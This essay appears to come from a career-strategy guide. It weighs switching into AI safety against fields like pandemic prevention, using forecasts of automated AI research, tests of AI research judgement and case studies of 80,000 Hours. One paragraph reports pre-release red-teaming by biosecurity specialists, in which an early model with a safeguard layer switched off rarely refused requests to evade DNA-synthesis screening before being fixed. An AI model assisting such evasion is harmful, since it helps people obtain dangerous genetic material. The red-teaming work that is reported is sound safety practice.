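Todd's range of 10 to 100 is for ten years of experience. If ability grows at a steady rate, five years would multiply it by about 3 to 10. Training first is therefore better in almost every case if the field stays the same size, but worse in most cases if the field grows by 40% a year. In this example, the field's growth matters more than the timeline. Raising growth from zero to 40% makes the break-even point five to eight times higher, while raising the chance of early automation from 20% to 80% makes it only two or three times higher.

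The bottom row undervalues training in the slow scenario, because 40% annual growth can't continue for 25 years. It would turn 1,100 workers into about five million. But the table gives the fast scenario no extra weight for being more dangerous. If a year's work did twice as much good in that scenario, the effect on her choice would be the same as doubling the scenario's odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%.

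### How soon forecasters expect automated research

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher.

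| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the latest estimate of AI's effect on progress | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff at AI companies report | Mid-2028 |

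The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods depend on data from one company, Anthropic. The largest influence on the forecast was an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

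METR stressed that the 80% was very uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but removed the detailed evidence for this from the public report. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so the score may be a poor guide to how well AI does work that lacks them.

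The group's own forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for automation, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change, and the forecasters said they felt somewhat more confident. Yet even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than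 a 4% chance to the speed-up that they inferred from METR's report in November, and they haven't settled why the model was wrong.

Other people expect slower progress, or at least give it more weight. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%, which leaves 40% for later dates. Todd said that forecasters he respected gave it perhaps a 10% chance of happening during 2026. He also takes seriously both a delay into the 2030s and a long plateau. Recent tests on ordinary office work somewhat support the slower view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

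Clark's 60% falls between the second and third columns of the break-even table, and the AI Futures Project's view is close to the third. In the third column, training has to make the graduate nearly ten times as productive to break even, even if the field grows by only 21% a year. That multiple is the top of Todd's range, so anyone who trusts the November forecast should prefer work they can start within months.

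All the November dates assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. People who helped bring that about would also give everyone else more time to train, which is another reason for those already able to do policy work to start now.

### What automation does to human fit

Someone who trains for five years is also betting that the skill will still be scarce afterwards. That already looks doubtful for some skills, since Chen and colleagues found that AI agents could significantly reduce alignment failures that benchmarks can measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that the field should hand over to AI agents all such "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can check. Human researchers would then have more time to work out how AI might cause harm, decide what to measure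 and interpret surprising results.

Until AI can do a whole job, it may make the people who work with it more valuable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Todd describes software engineers who each manage ten AI agents and feel busier than before, because people can't review the code fast enough. He expects the tasks left to humans to keep gaining value until AI can do nearly everything, after which their value will fall.

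Judging which research is worth doing is one of the tasks most likely to remain for people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

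Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar gap in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants.

These results suggest that people who can choose good research questions will stay scarce for longer than people who can carry out the research, but the inference is weak. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. The "correct" answers are also the preferences of people with only six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Baig and colleagues found that these researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, barely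 more often than they would by chance. Nobody carried out the proposals to learn which were better.

The models may also have failed for an easily fixed reason. Some pairs contained two answers to the same question, and Baig and colleagues told the researchers not to dwell on how well a proposal answered it. The models had the same instructions but still gave this a lot of weight. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, which is much closer to the human figure, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could discuss and change their judgements, while the models apparently could not.

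A different test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), found the opposite. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, with a separate AI agent to write the code, and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. On this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

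Both results can be right, because Sherburn fixed the problem in advance and tested how well the models designed experiments, whereas Baig and colleagues tested whether they could tell which projects were worth starting. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same division: the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. However, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found almost the reverse when they compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models matched researchers on broad directions and fell far behind on specific approaches. (Their method would also penalise a model for a good idea that no researcher had pursued.)

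A person planning five years of training shouldn't rely on any of these gaps lasting that long. Todd recommends looking for skills that are hard to automate completely, become more useful as AI improves, take other people a long time to learn, and are ones society could use much more of. Managing an organisation or negotiating in government fits this description at least as well as judging research proposals, and AI safety employers already struggle to find people who can do either.

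### Existing expertise and the rival causes

Todd says some people have moved into AI work within a few months by taking an introductory course, asking people in the field how they could help, applying widely and completing a project they could show employers. He admits that many of the jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two building a useful skill in government, a start-up or another cause, then try again. The graduate in the example should apply before she trains, even if she expects to need the training, because applying takes weeks and training takes years.

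Short timelines make existing expertise more valuable, because newcomers have less time to catch up. If training raised the epidemiologist's fit for AI from 0.7 to 3 while her fit for pandemic work stayed at 2.4, her fit ratio would drop from about 3.4 to 0.8, and she should move to AI at any break-even ratio above 0.8. If AI research will be automated in two years, she never gets the benefit of that training, and the relevant ratio is still 3.4. But people who expect powerful AI sooner also tend to think it more dangerous, which raises the break-even ratio, so short timelines don't automatically favour staying or moving.

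She may be able to work on AI risk without retraining. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how biosecurity specialists, drawing on knowledge of biology that takes years to acquire, tested OpenAI's model before its release. They received access on 26 October and delivered their first findings four days later. With one outer layer of safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous genetic material. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which within three weeks had supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

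AI will also change the work on smaller problems. Todd thinks people in global health should consider how to use AI and how it will affect their field. In animal welfare, Food Intelligence Lab has published a test of how well AI can predict the flavour of alternative proteins, based on more than 21,000 human tastings. Better predictions could help companies replace meat from factory farms. If AI doubles what one more worker achieves in both animal welfare and AI safety, the break-even ratio between them stays the same. If it automates much of safety research but little of bed net distribution, the ratio moves in favour of global health.

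Rapid progress reduces the value of some of this work too. If a scientist could develop a malaria vaccine in ten years, but AI would produce an equally good one in 12, her work would bring the vaccine forward by only two years. Bed nets that protect children this year keep their full value, so a person who expects rapid progress but stays in global health should lean towards work that helps people soon. The danger from pandemics may also grow, as Todd expects faster technological progress to bring engineered pandemics closer. He says protecting against them mainly takes engineering and company-building, so an engineer could be useful without first learning biology or machine learning.

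## Cases of people and organisations that made the choice

Gregory Lewis, a public health doctor, became a biosecurity researcher although he thought AI was the greater danger. He joined Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in October 2017 and studied for a doctorate in mathematical biology. In an April 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, he says that AI "seems to be like a bigger risk". He thought biology should have a smaller place than AI in effective altruism's portfolio but a larger one than nuclear weapons, though he called this a best guess and didn't hold it firmly.

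Lewis thought that few effective altruists worked on biology, and that its problems looked somewhat less hard than working out how to manage transformative AI. The treaty that bans biological weapons, for instance, had a staff of three or four and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Personal fit probably mattered too. Lewis is probably the biological-risk commenter on the 2018 post by D_M_x, who had also left public health and chose the field "for comparative advantage reasons".

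Whether these reasons were good enough depends on whose work we count when judging how crowded each field is. Simon Grimm, who works in biosecurity, cites a talk by Benjamin Todd in which 18% of engaged effective altruists worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity. AI alignment therefore had 4.5 times as many people, for a risk 3 times as large on Ord's estimates. If the two fields are equally tractable, the break-even ratio is 3 ÷ 4.5, or 0.67, and Lewis would have been right to choose biology even if he had been slightly better at AI. But governments also spend a lot on biosecurity. Lewis's profile of the problem puts total spending in the billions, equivalent to about $1 billion a year of well-directed money. If AI safety had a tenth of that, the break-even ratio would be 30.

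Lewis saw the large budget partly as an opportunity, because someone inside an existing institution can redirect money it already spends. The logarithmic formula leaves this out. If redirecting money made his work three times as effective, the ratio of 30 would fall to 10. Nobody measured his fit for either field, but among the biosecurity experts he met, he rated himself about average in credentials and below average in experience. Some of them had worked on preparedness since before he was born. A fit ratio of 10 would therefore have had to come mainly from his being bad at AI work, which is plausible for a doctor without training in it.

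Lewis's choice also assumes that biology could cause an existential catastrophe. When Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2025 that many generalists should leave AI for biosecurity, the philosopher David Thorstad replied that he had found it very hard to get anyone to tell him what worried them, and that what they did tell him was not very plausible. A colleague of Cotra's gave the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Lewis had conceded that civilisation might recover from even an enormous pandemic within a few hundred years, which would be a reason to favour working on AI.

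During the Covid pandemic he advised most effective altruists against switching to work on it, even though his own field had become the centre of attention. He called Covid probably "the least neglected topic on the planet", and said that caring about it gave nobody an advantage when so many others cared too. He was also annoyed by the amateurs who had switched anyway, whose advice so infuriated some experts he knew that they wanted to leave the movement. If he is right, people who enter a technical field without the background can achieve little themselves and also reduce what others achieve.

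### Todd's two decisions

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague, Matt, were each considering whether to run the charity or earn money to fund it. According to 80,000 Hours, they judged that Todd would be better at running it and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. They didn't need a break-even ratio, because both jobs served the same charity and swapping them would have meant worse management and less funding. If Todd had also been able to donate, say, $20,000 a year more than Matt, they would have had to ask whether his better management was worth more than that to the charity.

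Todd's next decision, whether to move into AI, was harder. By 2016 OpenAI existed, a much-discussed book had warned about superintelligence, and the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd explains that he stayed where he was because building effective altruism suited his skills better, AI was still very uncertain, and recruiting other people would multiply his effect. He says, "I almost wish I'd followed that advice more myself", because many who followed it now hold senior posts in safety research, nonprofits and government.

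We can judge that decision by comparing a year of Todd's own AI work in 2016 with the AI work of the people he recruited instead. If returns are logarithmic and the field grew by 21% a year, the lower of the recent estimates, earlier work was worth more. To match his own work, each year of his recruiting had to produce about 1.5 years of equally good AI work if his recruits started within two years. If they started ten years later, it had to produce almost seven years, or 29 if the field grew by 40% a year. A successful careers charity could easily meet the lowest of these targets, but anyone would struggle to meet the highest.

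His regret isn't strong evidence that he chose wrongly. He is comparing himself with people who took the advice and rose to the top, but those who took it and achieved little are harder to remember. He also now knows that AI advanced quickly. If it had stalled, betting on a community that could change causes would have looked wiser.

### From philosophy to AI policy

In the same interview, Todd describes the career of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in the philosophy of mind. She couldn't see how to have a big impact as a philosopher, so she explored policy and nonprofits and joined the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies research on behaviour to public policy. She then moved into AI ethics and policy. She eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and *TIME* named her one of the 100 most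 influential people in AI.

Todd uses her story to show that interest can follow skill, since she now finds the work fascinating. It also fits Karnofsky's advice to build a widely useful skill first, in this case policy analysis. It is less useful as a test of the trade-off between fit and scale, because she turned out to be good at the work on the larger problem. If the break-even ratio was 20, staying in philosophy would have been better only if her fit ratio exceeded 20. Her later success makes that look unlikely, but she could not have known how well she would do when she left philosophy.

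Examples like Whittlestone are a poor guide to the odds of success, because an adviser who wants to encourage people will choose them. Suppose five philosophers have reached influential posts in AI policy. A newcomer's chance would be 10% if 50 had tried and 1% if 500 had, but the five stories would be equally inspiring in both cases. People who spend a year in AI safety and leave have less reason to write about it, and a careers charity has less reason to interview them.

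We also can't know what would have happened otherwise. Whittlestone might have written philosophy that changed how people think about conscious machines. The think tank might have found someone almost as good to lead its team, in which case her move added less than her record suggests. A study could provide better evidence by asking everyone who is considering a move into AI how productive they expect to be in each field, then following them for several years, whether or not they move. It still couldn't show how each person would have done in the other field, but it would show how often people who expect to be good at AI work turn out to be.

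### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but still researched and promoted careers working on many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the charity explained that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that people have a chance to influence it before laws and norms are in place. It also said it didn't have enough staff to cover AI well, and wanted to do that first.

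In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) said that AGI was plausible by 2030. In early 2026 the charity replaced this with "within the next decade", explaining that it now considered 2030–2035 more likely than any time before 2030. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had defined AGI as a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is a lower bar than fully automating AI research.

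80,000 Hours wrote that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involve AGI, but that it still didn't think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. In April 2025, in the forum discussion of the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025), Bowerman described the practical changes.

| Programme | Plan from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% |
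| Articles | New ones only if they help AGI go well, with the old ones left online |
| Job board | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, and more automated selection in global health, climate change and animal welfare |
| Individual advice | Still open to people interested in other leading problems, but with a higher bar |
| Headhunting | Focused on AI, as before |

It also cut back on building the effective altruism community and planned little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. The cuts were deepest where other causes took up the most staff time. Listing a job at a malaria charity takes almost no time, but writing an article about malaria careers takes time that could be spent on AI.

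The break-even ratio applies to an article much as it does to a career. If an article on pandemics and an article on AI take equal effort, the pandemics article is better only if the ratio of people it recruits to people the AI article recruits exceeds the break-even ratio. That ratio could be from 0.4 to 44, depending on the risk estimate and the measure of crowding. 80,000 Hours' decision, which the charity called a bet, is clearly right if the ratio is near the top of this range and wrong if it is near the bottom.

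It is hard to tell whether the bet worked. Even if many more people have entered AI safety since 2025, funding for the field roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, which would have attracted people anyway.

### The case for advice on many causes

Many critics of 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI agreed that AI was the most important problem. One commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but thought that a central organisation shouldn't focus entirely on one cause when the ranking of causes is so uncertain. He pointed to a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. If 80,000 Hours lost 30% of its audience, the share of the remaining audience going into AI would have to rise by 43% to keep the number of AI recruits the same. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, accepted that the audience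 might shrink, but hoped to attract older people and others who respond to urgency.

A commenter called Rockwell argued that if transformative AI is only five years away, people who have spent their careers reducing nuclear risk should be doing their most effective work right now, whether or not they believe in short timelines. Rockwell said the same of experts building defences against pandemics. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours mostly agreed. He replied that work on nuclear and biological risk remained important, and that 80,000 Hours would still cover it where it helped the world through the arrival of AGI.

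These risk estimates support Rockwell for some specialists. If the fields are equally tractable and crowded, the superforecasters' estimates imply that a nuclear expert should stay if she is more than 5 times as productive in her own field as she would be in AI. Someone with 20 years of contacts in arms control could well meet that threshold, especially if AI will arrive before she can retrain. On Ord's estimates she would have to be 100 times as productive, so staying is hard to justify unless she would be nearly useless in AI or the nuclear field is now much more neglected.

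This argument is less damaging to 80,000 Hours than it first appears, because established experts don't need a careers charity's advice to stay in their jobs. The people most affected are students who might have become experts. Rockwell worried about them too, and wanted 80,000 Hours to start its AI work under a new name and keep a smaller version of the old service. Koehler replied that a second website would take time to build and attract readers, and that an organisation committed to no particular cause ought to tell people which problem it believes is most pressing.

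Other critics disliked sending undecided people to an adviser who had already decided. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop referring new members to 80,000 Hours. But Neel Nanda thought the change was an improvement, because an adviser with strong views should admit to them. Another commenter, Jason, replied that an adviser must first decide whether to influence people, and how much. He thought 80,000 Hours had moved from making decisions jointly with the people it advised towards recruiting for the jobs it judged best.

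Advisers who cover many causes leave more of that judgement to the person. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep teaching people how to compare problems instead of recommending a single answer. 80,000 Hours pointed readers to Probably Good, a careers organisation covering a range of causes, and to Animal Advocacy Careers. One commenter proposed sending people interested in AI or other existential risks to 80,000 Hours, people interested in animals to Animal Advocacy Careers, and everyone else to Probably Good. This division of labour makes the decision by 80,000 Hours much less harmful if the other organisations can grow, but Nick Laing, another critic, called them "minnows" compared with 80,000 Hours.

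80,000 Hours can tell the epidemiologist which AI jobs exist and what they require, which she needs to know to estimate her fit for them. It will do little new research on pandemic jobs unrelated to AI, so she needs someone else's help to estimate the other half of the ratio. If she hears only from people who know about AI jobs, she will probably underestimate what she could do by staying.

A forum post accused 80,000 Hours of treating the comparison of causes as finished. Koehler denied this and said that its chief executive had recently spent several weeks assessing which AI problems were most pressing, comparing AI-assisted coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment. That comparison takes for granted that AI comes first. A commenter, untanglerfish 1, asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated level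 or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but would set a fairly high threshold for changing course. Koehler wrote that if AI progressed slowly, the charity's reputation might suffer, but the world would probably be better off.

### Reasons that are not about impact

Judging by their donations, some people choose causes for reasons other than impact. Todd told 80,000 Hours that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem still donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. He believed that Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had given to a shrimp welfare project. Personal fit can't explain these donations, because a dollar buys the same amount whoever gives it. Todd thinks that working on one cause and donating to another would be best only if the returns to money and labour differed to quite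 an extreme degree. Some of these donors may doubt their own ranking of causes, and others may feel that they owe something to people and animals who are suffering now, however large the risk from AI.

The same motives affect career choices, where it is easier to describe them as fit. When Todd and Matt divided their jobs, they also wanted work they would enjoy. Enjoyment can increase someone's impact by making them work better or stay longer, but beyond that it is a personal reason for choosing a job. Cotra's advice to generalists combines both kinds of reason. She thought a move to biosecurity should appeal to people with engineering backgrounds, which is a matter of fit, and to people who find it hard to feel good about AI work because they can't tell whether it helps. Their difficulty might mean that the work is less likely to help, or only that uncertainty is unpleasant to live with.

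Family is a clearer example. In the invented figures at the start, the epidemiologist would do twice as much good in AI as in pandemic prevention. Suppose the AI job is abroad and her father is ill. If she stays to look after him, she gives up half the good she could have done, and most people would say she has made a good decision. She would be wrong to double her estimate of her fit for pandemic work to make staying look just as effective, because she will need an honest estimate to decide what to do when her circumstances change.

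Many moral views allow people to give extra weight to their own lives and to those close to them, so a person can have a duty to do a lot of good without having to do the most good possible. This allowance excuses less as the stakes rise. Someone may reasonably refuse to move abroad for a job that would do twice as much good, but refusing is harder to justify if the job would do 4,000 times as much, as it would on one of the earlier calculations that count future generations. The size of AI risk therefore matters even to people who reject a duty to always maximise their impact.

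People may refuse to work for an AI company because of the likely consequences or as a matter of integrity. In the discussion of the 2025 decision, Geoffrey Miller accused 80,000 Hours of having done harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join such companies, where in his view they lent respectability to a reckless race. Koehler was much less pessimistic about the chances of AGI going well, and thought the new strategy left room for work on how to pause or slow its development. Their disagreement is about consequences, and evidence could in principle settle it. A person who agrees with Miller should give the job a negative value, and no amount of fit would make it worth taking. But some people would refuse as a matter of integrity even if they became convinced that their presence would make the company safer, because they don't want to take part in building something they believe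 could kill everyone.
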